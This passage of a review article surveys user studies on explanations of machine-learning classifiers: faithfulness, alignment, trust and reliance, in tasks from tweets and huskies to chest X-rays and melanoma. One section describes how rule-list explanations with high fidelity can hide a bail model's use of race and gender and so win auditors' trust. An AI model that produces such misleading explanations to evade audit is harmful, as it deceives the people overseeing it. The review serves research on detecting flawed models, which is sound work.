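Most people kept their own answers when the AI disagreed with them, and both groups switched to its answer only 8% of the time. This was sensible, since they were right about two-thirds of the time on their own. Of the 40 people who saw explanations, 7 switched at least once, compared with 10 of the 40 who saw none. Median reported trust was slightly higher with explanations (-0.22 against -0.55 on a scale from -2 to +2), but only 31 people completed that questionnaire. None of these differences was significant.

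Of the 23 participants who described the explanations, only two called them implausible. Nobody remarked that some explanations praised the singer's delivery or the tempo, although the AI supposedly knew only the artist, the country and the lyrics. One person did notice that explanations for different songs contradicted each other. So participants mostly failed to detect unfaithfulness even when there were clues. Because the study had no condition with faithful explanations, it cannot show whether they would have earned more trust.

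Wang, Zhou and colleagues included both in *Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust*. Thirty people predicted school students' grades from details such as study time and absences, with the help of explanations from LIME or a similar method, SHAP. The researchers edited some explanations by hand to match a ranking of how important each feature was to the model, and edited others to contradict it. A third condition had no explanation.

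Reported trust did not differ significantly between the three. The study also measured what it calls behaviour-based trust, which is the share of appropriate decisions a person made. This was higher with either explanation than with none, and did not differ between the faithful and unfaithful ones. It is closer to a test score than to a measure of reliance, because someone can decide well without trusting the model, or decide badly because they followed it.

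The study's definition of faithfulness is also a problem. It ranked the features by permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among all the students and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. This ranking describes the model's behaviour over the whole group, so an explanation of one student's grade could be faithful and still rank the features differently. But participants saw the ranking and could compare the explanations with it, which most users of a classifier cannot do. They reported no more trust in the matching explanations, which is weak evidence that people care little about faithfulness even when they can check it.

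Wang and colleagues also varied robustness, which is how stable an explanation remains when the input changes slightly. People made more appropriate decisions with stable explanations but did not report more trust. Users can at least see stability by comparing the explanations of two nearly identical cases.

### When the answer is not what people expected

Papenmeier and colleagues explain several of their results by "expectation mismatch", the idea that trust falls when an answer or explanation differs from what the user expected. When the classifier was 76% accurate and the highlighted words were random, people had reason to be surprised by both the mistakes and the highlights. The idea fits unaligned explanations well because they conflict with what people know, but people have no reason to be surprised by an unfaithful explanation that looks sensible.

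In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues measured such surprises directly. They asked 218 people to rate how well six applicants suited a job in insurance, from 0 to 100. Participants saw each applicant's CV and an algorithm's score. For three applicants the score matched an earlier assessment by psychology students, and for the other three it was 40% too low. After each rating, participants said whether the algorithm had given the value they expected and how much they trusted it.

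Average trust was 2.97 out of 5 for the accurate scores and 2.53 for the low ones. Once the analysis controlled for how expected each score was, accuracy made no further difference to reported trust. This supports the idea of expectation mismatch but does not prove it, because participants rated their trust in a score and how expected it was at the same time. Someone who disliked a score may have rated it low on both.

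Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features had raised or lowered the score. When the score was too low, the researchers skewed the bars as well. One chart showed the final grade counting strongly against an applicant whose CV listed an above-average grade. In effect, these charts faithfully showed bad reasoning, and Hunsicker and colleagues hoped they would expose the error.

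The charts had the opposite effect. When the scores were wrong, people who saw charts kept their ratings closer to them than people who didn't. The difference was small, about 3 points out of 100 judging by the reported correlation. When the score was accurate, the charts made no significant difference. The printed p-value for the interaction between explanations and accuracy is below 0.001, but it should be about 0.007, which is still significant.

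This result seems to contradict the experiment with cats and dogs, but there people could see at a glance that a box on the grass was wrong. The bar charts named sensible features, and only the direction of their influence was wrong, so people had to compare each bar with the CV to find the error. A measure of alignment based only on whether an explanation picks out the right features would give these charts a perfect score.

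Participants may not have examined the explanations closely. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports an online study in which people often spent little time on the explanations and did not always consider them in detail. If participants in this experiment did the same, the mere presence of a chart may have reassured them. Papenmeier and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and others in which people complied with a request more often when it came with a reason, even an uninformative one. When the request was more demanding, only an informative reason helped.

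In cell B, then, a faithful explanation of a flaw lowers trust only if people notice the flaw. Experts in the Harvard study could notice it easily because the highlight was clearly on or off the target.

### What people report and what they do

The tweet study measured reliance as well as reported trust. The 97% accurate classifier was wrong about roughly one tweet in each set of 15. Among people who had first sorted that tweet correctly, 36% switched to the classifier's wrong answer when they saw faithful words, 17% when they saw random words and 6% when they saw no explanation. Yet the people who saw no explanation reported the most trust, so faithful words seem to have lowered reported trust while making people follow the classifier more.

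These percentages are based on about one tweet per person. With 32 people in a group, 36% is about 11 people and 6% is about 2. Papenmeier and colleagues call the behavioural results ambiguous. People may also switch for reasons other than trust. A highlighted word can make a tweet look more offensive on a second reading, so they change their minds because of the tweet itself. Hunsicker and colleagues cite a later journal version of this work, *It's Complicated* (Papenmeier and others, 2022), as further evidence that trust and behaviour do not always match.

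In a larger experiment, reported in *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 298 people predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. They received advice from an imaginary AI that was right about 11 of the 15 students. The correlation between people's reported trust and the share of the AI's answers they accepted was only 0.25, so differences in one account for about 6% of the differences in the other.

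Part of the reason is that people can agree with an AI without trusting it, if they would have given the same answer anyway. Half of the participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, and they changed their minds 35% of the time when the AI disagreed. But the correlation between this rate and reported trust was also 0.25, so accidental agreement cannot be the only reason.

The effect of explanations also depended on whether people answered before seeing the AI's answer. Among people who answered first, those who saw explanations reported slightly more trust than those who did not (3.34 against 3.20 out of 5). Among people who saw the AI's answer immediately, those who saw explanations reported slightly less trust (3.09 against 3.25). Researchers who used only one of these procedures could have concluded that explanations help or that they harm, depending on which one they used.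 The Harvard participants classified each image before they saw the explanation, so the results might differ in a hospital where the AI's answer appears first.

Answering first also made people more likely to accept the AI's wrong answers, although designers often recommend the procedure to prevent this. People who said they knew the subject well reported more trust in the AI but did not rely on it more.

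Together, these studies suggest that the Harvard trust scores may not predict behaviour. A doctor might recommend a model and then overrule it on a difficult case, or reject it and still let its answer influence her. Testing whether the scores predict behaviour requires trials that record clinicians' decisions on individual patients.

### What each design could separate

None of these experiments varied accuracy, faithfulness and alignment independently, but the tweet task could be extended to do so. For cell C, researchers could highlight insults that the classifier had ignored. For cell B, they could train a classifier to rely on a planted shortcut, such as a harmless hashtag that appears in offensive tweets, and highlight the hashtag. Running all four cells at two levels of accuracy would take eight groups, one fewer than Papenmeier and colleagues used. Some participants would also need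 to know how faithful the highlights were.

| Study | What varied | What stayed fixed | What the design could not separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, speed dates | Stated and observed accuracy | No explanations | Accuracy was the only subject |
| Ventura and colleagues, skin lesions | Introduction to the model; set of cases | Layout of scores and saliency map | Accuracy and other differences between the sets |
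| Papenmeier and colleagues, tweets | Accuracy; influential, random or no words | Task and number of highlighted words | Faithfulness and alignment |
| Nourani and colleagues, cats and dogs | Accuracy; aligned, unaligned or no boxes | Pictures and style of boxes | Unaligned boxes that are faithful (B) and unfaithful (D) |
| Spillner and colleagues, Eurovision | Bogus explanation or none | Accuracy of 50% | Unfaithfulness and the presence of any explanation |
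| Wang and colleagues, school grades | Faithfulness; robustness; LIME or SHAP | Prediction model | Trust and skill at the task |
| Hunsicker and colleagues, job applicants | Accurate or low scores; chart or none | Size of the error and type of chart | Wrong scores and wrong-looking charts |
| Spillner and colleagues, university students | Order of answers; explanation or none | Accuracy of 73% | Presence and quality of explanations |

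## Audits in which the classifier really had a flaw

The Harvard study used hypothetical models, but other researchers have built classifiers with a known flaw, shown people explanations of them, and asked whether they would use the classifiers. In these studies, saying yes is a mistake.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

The best-known example comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained a classifier to tell huskies from wolves, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier then labelled 60 other photographs "wolf" if they had snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

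"Why Should I Trust You?" describes an experiment with 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. The students saw ten photographs that a classifier had labeled as wolves or huskies. Eight labels were correct. The other two photographs were a husky on snow, which the classifier called a wolf, and a wolf without snow, which it called a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again.

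Of the 27 students, 10 trusted the classifier before seeing the explanations and 3 did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25.

Ribeiro and colleagues argue that people usually know something about the task and can use this knowledge to accept or reject a prediction once they see the reasons for it. The experiment extends this argument from single predictions to a whole model, so an explanation that highlights the wrong thing, as in cell B, is a reason to reject the classifier.

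The experiment had no comparison group. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look without any explanation, and being asked the same question twice can make people think their first answer was wrong. The sample was also small, and the p-value depends on how many students changed their minds in each direction. It is 0.016 if seven lost their trust and nobody gained any, but 0.09 if ten lost it and three gained it.

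*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) reused the task with separate groups of people, but asked them to predict the classifier's answers rather than say whether they trusted it. Half of the classifier's answers in the test were wrong, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), so someone who simply named the animal would score 50%. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis that covers the same method, reports that people were worse at predicting a classifier with uninformative explanations than with none.

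In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues used two classifiers that sorted online messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The first was 94.0% accurate on test messages, partly because it relied on words in the message headers. The word "Posting", for example, appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The researchers trained the second classifier without many of these words, and it was 88.6% accurate on the same test. On web pages from other sources, the first classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3% and the second's to 69.0%.

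People recruited online saw explanations from both classifiers side by side and were good at choosing the one that did better on the web pages. The other classifier had higher test accuracy, but the paper does not describe showing participants the accuracy figures, so it is unclear whether they would have believed the explanations over the test. Choosing between two classifiers is also easier than judging one, since a person can prefer the less strange of the two without thinking that either is fit to use. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) treats choosing and judging as separate experimental designs.

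A third possible response to an unaligned explanation is to repair the model. Ribeiro and colleagues let online workers delete words that seemed irrelevant. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes of work per classifier in total, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science students similarly marked which of a model's concepts were spurious.

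### Planted shortcuts as ground truth

Later studies planted shortcuts more systematically. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) placed pictures of birds against a sky and dogs in a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell them apart. Given only the backgrounds, the network chose the animal that had been paired with each one 97% of the time.

This proves that the network had learned the backgrounds, but it could also have learned the animals. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used a stricter test in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to sort X-rays of children's hands into five stages of development, after adding a hospital tag, "MGH", to every training X-ray from the pre-puberty group. They took X-rays that a network had put in other groups, added the tag, and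 counted how many moved to the pre-puberty group. If more than 85% moved, they classed the network as flawed. To count as normal, a network had to stay below 10% for every group and every shortcut they tested.

Planting a shortcut provides ground truth, a correct answer to check against, for both faithfulness and alignment. The researchers know whether the network uses the tag because they can add it and watch the answer change. They also know that a hospital's initials have no bearing on a child's development, so a map that highlights them is unaligned. The four cells can therefore contain real classifiers:

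| | Map highlights the bones | Map highlights the tag |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal network** | A: faithful, aligned | D: unfaithful, unaligned |
| **Network that relies on the tag** | C: unfaithful, aligned | B: faithful, unaligned |

The researchers also know exactly where the tag is, so software can compare each map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The similarity score is close to 0 for two random images and 1 for identical ones. On tagged hand X-rays, the four saliency methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for the flawed network. They should have scored much lower for the normal network, but they scored between 0.46 and 0.61. In a similar test with photographs of dogs, the scores were 0.71 to 0.88 for the flawed network and 0.73 to 0.81 for the normal one. Some of this similarity may come from areas that are blank in both maps, but cell D still seems to be a real danger.

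A network trained without the planted feature may also respond slightly to it. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognise emotions from recordings with added coughs. The explanations located the coughs well, with an AUC of 0.92. But the explanation for a second network, trained on the original recordings, also gave a cough some weight. The paper calls this reasonable, since that network had probably been trained on very few coughs and might react to one. If it did react, the weight was not an error in the explanation.

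Planted shortcuts can also be used to test audits that need no human judge. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five shortcuts, and the classifiers learned four. An automated system described three of those four clearly, but described the other, the sound of wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms. Someone still has to decide what to do about such a report, and the study did not test how people would respond to one.

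### Do people judge the labels or the explanations?

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people, most of whom had experience with machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs with a model's predicted breeds and saliency maps. They rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and gave a reason.

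One of the five conditions used a sound model. Another used a model that had learned to identify ten dog breeds from planted backgrounds, such as snow for Great Pyrenees and blue sky for Chihuahuas. The other three used a model trained on random labels, a model whose last layer had been reset to random numbers, and a sound model tested on breeds that were not in its training data.

Participants firmly rejected the models in these last three conditions, usually because the predicted breeds were wrong. The paper concludes that people rely mainly on predicted labels and fail to identify defective models from saliency maps.

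The results for the background model don't fit this conclusion so well. The researchers tested it on dogs in front of the matching backgrounds, where its answers should mostly have been right, so the labels gave people little reason to reject it. Most participants explained their rating by choosing the statement that the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected. These are the average ratings for three saliency methods:

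| Saliency method | Sound model | Background model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 | −1.5 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 | −1.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 | +0.2 |

With the first two methods, participants rated the flawed model 1.5 to 1.8 steps lower, which is close to the Harvard experts' gap of 1.25 to 1.81 steps between cells A and B. The similarity is encouraging because these participants saw maps from real networks and saliency methods rather than from a drawing program.

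The flawed model's photographs showed dogs in artificial scenes, which could have lowered the ratings by themselves. No group saw the photographs and labels without maps, so the effect of the scenes was not measured separately. But the scenes were probably not the main cause, because the ratings did not fall with Integrated Gradients.

The result for Integrated Gradients is also surprising because, in the test with birds and dogs, its maps were the closest of all 15 methods to an ideal map that highlighted only the background. Those maps came from a different network, so the comparison is loose, but a method can apparently score well on a measure of faithfulness and still produce maps from which people learn little. Participants also rated the sound model low when they saw this method's maps, perhaps because they found them hard to read.

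People seem to judge a classifier by its labels when the labels are obviously wrong, and by its maps when the labels look right and the maps are clear. Adebayo and colleagues note that their participants could recognise the dogs, and that people might behave differently in an unfamiliar task.

### When nobody mentions the shortcut

Two years later, in the study that also used hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers on the same scale. About half the participants had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned only some participants that the model might rely on a spurious signal.

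Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, or only the model's predictions. The first kind was a saliency map. The second, called TCAV, measures how strongly the model's answer depends on a concept that the user chooses, such as floppy ears or a tag. The third lists the training examples that most influenced an answer. The table shows the median ratings:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
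|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The paper concludes that none of the explanations worked without a warning, and that only TCAV worked with one. This is right if an explanation works only when people reject the flawed model. But even without a warning, all three kinds made people more doubtful of the model, lowering its median rating from 4 to 3, and the paper marks these results as statistically significant.

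Doubt is useful only if it is directed at the flawed model. Training examples lowered ratings of the sound model as much as those of the flawed one, so they seem to have made people more cautious in general. With saliency maps or TCAV, unwarned participants' median rating of the sound model stayed at 4. These differences may not be reliable, because warned participants who saw no explanation rated the flawed model above the sound one, and the only obvious explanations for that are chance or the choice of images.

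A warning should help because these methods reveal a shortcut only to someone who checks the right images or tests the right concept. A saliency map can highlight a tag only if the X-ray has one, and TCAV can detect reliance on a tag only if the user thinks to test for it. In the husky experiment, half of the photographs probably showed snow, so the students could hardly miss it. If 5% of a hospital's X-rays have a tag, an auditor who looks at ten random X-rays has a 60% chance of seeing no tag.

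Some shortcuts are hard to find even when the auditor knows about them. When the researchers blurred the backgrounds of one class instead of adding a tag, the saliency maps' similarity to the ideal map fell to between 0.13 and 0.35, and TCAV also failed to detect the blur. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts, but it evaluates the explanations rather than people's verdicts.

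### An accurate imitation with the wrong reasons

In the husky experiment, people rejected a flawed model because its explanations exposed the flaw. *How do I fool you?*, by Lakkaraju and Bastani, shows what can happen when an explanation hides a classifier's flaw. The researchers used records of about 32,000 American defendants released on bail to build a classifier that predicted who would flee or commit another crime.

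The researchers first asked 47 law students which of 37 features such a model should and should not use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted it to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two desired features.

The model was a short list of if-then rules, although participants did not know this. The researchers could therefore show some people the model itself and show others one of three explanations, each a different list of rules that imitated the model's predictions. An explanation's fidelity was the share of defendants for whom it gave the same prediction as the model. Of the 47 students, 41 took part in this stage and said whether they trusted the model enough to deploy it.

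| What participants saw | Race and gender | Jail and court history | Fidelity | Trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with both | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with neither | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with desired features only | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The groups were small. The percentages fit groups of 11, 10, 10 and 8 people, or 39 in total, not the reported 41. Still, one of the 11 people who saw the model's real rules trusted it, compared with seven of the eight who saw the last explanation. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.001).

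Hiding race and gender clearly mattered. Adding the desired features may not have, since chance could easily produce a difference between 70% and 88% in groups this small. The students' written reasons were also mostly about whether race and gender appeared. An explanation that omits what experts object to may therefore be enough to win their trust, even if it lacks what they expect.

The misleading explanations were possible because permitted features can predict prohibited ones. For example, a classifier might assess 1,000 defendants, half from each of two ethnic groups, and mark everyone in the first group as risky and nobody in the second. If 490 people in the first group rent their homes and 10 own them, and the numbers are reversed in the second group, the explanation "renters are risky" matches the classifier for 980 of the 1,000 people, so its fidelity is 98%. An auditor who checked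 20 random cases would have a 67% chance of finding no disagreement.

The explanation accurately predicts the classifier's outputs, but it does so from housing, which the classifier does not use. If we change a defendant's ethnic group and leave their housing alone, the classifier's answer always changes and the explanation's prediction never does.

The paper proves that a misleading explanation can have perfect fidelity by using a permitted feature that always matches a prohibited one. It also covers less extreme cases. Suppose the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the model 1% of the time, and the best classifier without prohibited features disagrees with the model 2% of the time. Suppose also that leaving these features out of an explanation of the second classifier doesn't reduce the explanation's fidelity to that classifier. Then some explanation without prohibited features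 must disagree with the original model at most 1% + 2 × 2% = 5% of the time. Prohibited features are easier to hide when the permitted ones can reconstruct them more accurately.

Fidelity fails here because it is scored on real defendants, among whom ethnic group and housing are correlated. If we tested the explanation "renters are risky" on altered records in which the two varied independently, it would agree with the classifier only half the time. An F-score, which uses altered copies, could therefore reveal that the explanation substitutes housing for ethnic group, but only if the alterations separate the two.

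The last two explanations in the table belong in cell C because they look right but give the wrong reasons. A fidelity score would put them in cell A, so a layperson who relied on the score and an expert who relied on alignment would both recommend the model.

The law students were not careless. Unlike the Harvard experts, they had no sign that the explanation was unfaithful. The researchers warned them that the explanations were correlational, not causal, but that warning applies equally to good explanations.

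The remaining six students used an interactive version that let them explore different explanations, for example by asking how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to show that this works in general, but the approach makes sense because it is harder to mislead users who can choose their own questions.

### Faithful explanations that people misread

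Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether 350 people would notice bias in a model that predicted whether borrowers would repay on time. Among the applicants shown, it predicted repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women. The model used gender directly in one version and, in the other, the applicant's university, from a list that included women's colleges.

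The model was a weighted sum, so the researchers could base the explanations on its actual weights. The explanations helped people see that the model was unfair when the bias came directly from gender, but not when it came through the university. They were faithful in both cases, but when a chart showed that a particular college counted against an applicant, people had to connect the college with gender to see what was wrong.

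People did not resist the unfairness even when they noticed it. In both versions, people who saw explanations approved fewer women than people who saw none. When the bias came through the university, people who already had explanations became more aware of it and approved more women after the researchers told them the model was biased. An auditor may therefore need facts about the data as well as a faithful explanation.

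*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) reports a better result for a visualization designed to be easy to understand. People trusted a fair model 0.44 standard deviations more than an unfair one. If we picked one person at random from those who saw each model, the person who saw the fair model would report more trust about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Many people would still trust the unfair model.

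Explanations can also raise trust without giving any reasons. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the American bar exam and everyone else would pass. It was 93.7% accurate, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been 94.8% accurate.

The study showed 83 people the model's predictions for eight candidates. One group saw only the candidates' profiles and a note about who had made the model. A second also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw these plus charts of each candidate's features and the real results of similar candidates. All this information was correct, but none of it showed which features the model used.

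The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two. Its average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for the first group. The second group averaged 20.1, which did not differ significantly from either. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody fully worked out the rule.

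An explanation can therefore be unfaithful to a model even when each of its statements is accurate. The charts correctly described the candidates and the training data, but they encouraged people to think that the model used grades and class rank. A viewer who approved of the model because these features seemed sensible would have been mistaken about how it worked.

### Keeping everything else the same

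When researchers build a real flaw into a classifier, they can check whether each participant's verdict is right, but other parts of the experiment become harder to control. The husky and bail experiments had no sound model for comparison, so a participant who rejected every model would have got a perfect score. The dog-breed studies included sound models, which made it possible to see that training examples lowered trust in sound and flawed models alike.

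Some of these audits also make it hard to separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of visible mistakes. The students judging huskies saw the classifier make two mistakes in ten answers, and most of them distrusted it before they saw an explanation. In the 2020 dog-breed study, three of the four defects produced visibly wrong labels. The bail experiment separated the two effects better, because every group judged the same model and only the explanation changed. But its misleading explanations all had high fidelity, so it could not test whether a low fidelity score would have reduced trust.

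An experiment with a planted shortcut could combine the strengths of these designs and the Harvard study. Researchers could choose tagged X-rays from the pre-puberty group that both the normal network and the tag-reliant network classify correctly. They could show participants the same X-rays, labels and accuracy figures for both networks, and pair each network with a map of either the bones or the tag. Each map would come with an honest statement of how faithful it was.

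It would be correct to recommend the model in cells A and D and reject it in B and C. Someone who followed only alignment would recommend the model in A and C, and someone who followed only the faithfulness score would recommend it in A and B, so each would be right in two of the four cells.

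## Doctors and laypeople deciding on single predictions

Most people who use a classifier at work decide case by case whether to accept its prediction, and never recommend or reject the classifier as a whole. In the Harvard study, doctors judged models more favorably when their maps matched medical knowledge. If doctors treat single predictions the same way, they would probably accept those whose explanations match medical knowledge and overrule the others, even when this leads them to the wrong answer. Laypeople cannot tell the two kinds of explanation apart, so they would probably respond to something else, such as how fluent or confident an explanation sounds.

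### Correct explanations and faithful ones

Several trials have recorded such decisions, but they usually rated explanations for correctness rather than faithfulness. In these trials, an explanation is correct if what it says about the patient is medically true. Some papers use "correctness" and "faithfulness" as synonyms.

Suppose a classifier detects a pneumothorax from the chest drain, and a text explanation describes a thin line at the edge of the collapsed lung. If the X-ray shows this line, the explanation is correct, but it is unfaithful because the classifier did not use the line. An explanation that mentioned the drain would be correct and faithful, but no radiologist would accept it as a reason for the diagnosis. If the text described a line that was not on the X-ray, it would be incorrect but aligned, because it would name a feature that radiologists look for.

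A doctor looking at an X-ray can check whether an explanation is correct, but not whether it is faithful. Correctness is also the closest measure of alignment in most of these trials, because specialists rated it by comparing the explanation with what they knew and saw.

### When a correct explanation misleads

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays. They targeted people without specialist training in radiology, who might benefit most from help. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each one, an AI suggested a finding, such as pneumonia, and it was right 70% of the time. Participants saw the suggestion alone for 20 X-rays, with a heatmap for 20, with a text explanation for 20, and with both for 20. Three radiologists had rated the correctness of every explanation from 1 to 7.

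The four conditions did not differ significantly when averaged over all the X-rays. But when the AI was wrong, participants who saw only text were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those who saw only a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both.

Explanations rated highly for correctness helped when the AI's suggestion was right and did harm when it was wrong. When a wrong suggestion came with a highly rated text explanation, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the suggestion than when they saw no explanation. When right suggestions had good explanations and wrong ones had poor explanations, text and heatmap together made participants 6.3 points more accurate than no explanation.

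A correct explanation can mislead. In one of the study's examples, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs of the lungs, but its explanations got high ratings. Bleeding, pneumonia and fluid can all produce white patches on an X-ray, so an explanation that points to the patches is true even when the diagnosis is wrong. A doctor who checks will find the patches and may feel that she has confirmed the diagnosis, although they do not show which disease the patient has.

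A good explanation can mislead a doctor even when she follows a sensible rule. Kayser and colleagues report that explanations were generally much less correct when the suggestion was wrong. Suppose, with made-up figures, that 60% of right suggestions and 30% of wrong ones come with a good explanation. Since 70% of all suggestions are right, a good explanation raises the probability that a suggestion is right to 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.09) ≈ 82%, and a poor one lowers it to 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.21) ≈ 57%. A doctor who trusts suggestions more when their explanations are good will do better on average, but she will also be more likely to accept a wrong suggestion that has a good explanation.

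These doctors and students therefore responded to something like alignment, as one would expect from the Harvard study, but the response was weaker for text. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, participants were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with a heatmap, because they tended to agree with text anyway. They also liked text best, with about 78% ranking the text-only model first or second of the four. On average they thought the heatmap model was 17% less accurate, although the same classifier had made all the suggestions.

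The study did not measure faithfulness. The software that wrote the text had learned from radiologists' reports, and it received the classifier's diagnosis and the classifier's representation of the image. It could write what a radiologist would say in support of that diagnosis, even if the classifier had based the diagnosis on something else. The heatmaps, made with Grad-CAM, may not have been faithful either.

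### Maps that should have been a warning

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a more direct test, which used a flawed model whose maps look wrong. In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Six of the descriptions came with AI predictions, and 226 of the participants also saw image explanations of these predictions.

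Some predictions came from a standard model and others from one deliberately biased, for example, to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations of the biased predictions highlighted parts of the X-ray irrelevant to the diagnosis. These cases resemble cell B (faithful and unaligned), where a careful expert should lose confidence in the model.

Without AI, participants made the right diagnosis 73% of the time. These are the changes from that baseline, in percentage points:

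| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations of the biased model recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, and the difference was not significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so the explanations may have helped a fair amount or not at all. Either way, they did not fully protect the clinicians from the model's errors.

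This is hard to reconcile with the ratings from the Harvard doctors, who scored X-ray models more than a step lower when the map was unaligned. One likely reason is that the Harvard participants only had to judge the model, and they had to rely mostly on the map. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' trial were trying to diagnose a patient from symptoms, history and an X-ray as well as a prediction. They may have given the map little attention, or not known how to interpret it. They were also hospital generalists, who may know less than radiologists about which regions of an X-ray matter.

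### Dermatologists and reasons like their own

Other researchers have tried to increase trust by making explanations resemble those of experts. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda et al., 2024) describes a system that tells melanomas from harmless moles, gives its reasons in text and marks the relevant regions. Its explanations overlapped closely with those of the 116 dermatologists who took part. The dermatologists trusted this system more than a conventional AI that gave no reasons, and they were more confident in their own diagnoses when they used it.

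This fits the idea that experts trust aligned explanations, but no group saw unaligned ones, so the mere presence of an explanation could have had the same effect. Greater confidence is also useful only if the diagnoses are accurate. In a later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), explanations improved dermatologists' accuracy by 2.8 percentage points compared with AI without explanations.

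### Laypeople who follow the text

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared laypeople with doctors on a much larger scale. *Nature Medicine* published the study under a new title in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

The 623 laypeople read a short guide to melanoma and then judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about 10 of the 12. Depending on their group, participants saw only its prediction and confidence, or also a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a text by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The table shows how their accuracy changed with the AI's help, in percentage points:

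| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Language-model text | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Every kind of explanation made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, and text had the largest effect. Compared with showing the prediction alone, neither the gain from text when the AI was right nor the loss when it was wrong was significant separately, but the combined pattern was (p ≈ 0.03).

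Text still gave the best overall result, an improvement of 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone, because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If people had reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, those who saw text would have done better without any AI once its accuracy fell below about 61%, and text would have lost its advantage over the prediction alone below about 58%.

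Laypeople did not seem to judge the text explanations by their quality, which three dermatologists rated for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, laypeople gained roughly 11 points more from text than from a heatmap. When the AI was wrong, well-rated texts lowered their performance by 12 points more than well-rated heatmaps did. Zewe adds in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news report on the study, that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

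One of the study's examples resembles the misleading explanations in the chest X-ray trial. The AI misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, and the text explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match. Participants had just read in the guide that asymmetry is a recognised warning sign, but had not learned that harmless moles can be asymmetrical too, so the reason could seem sensible to them.

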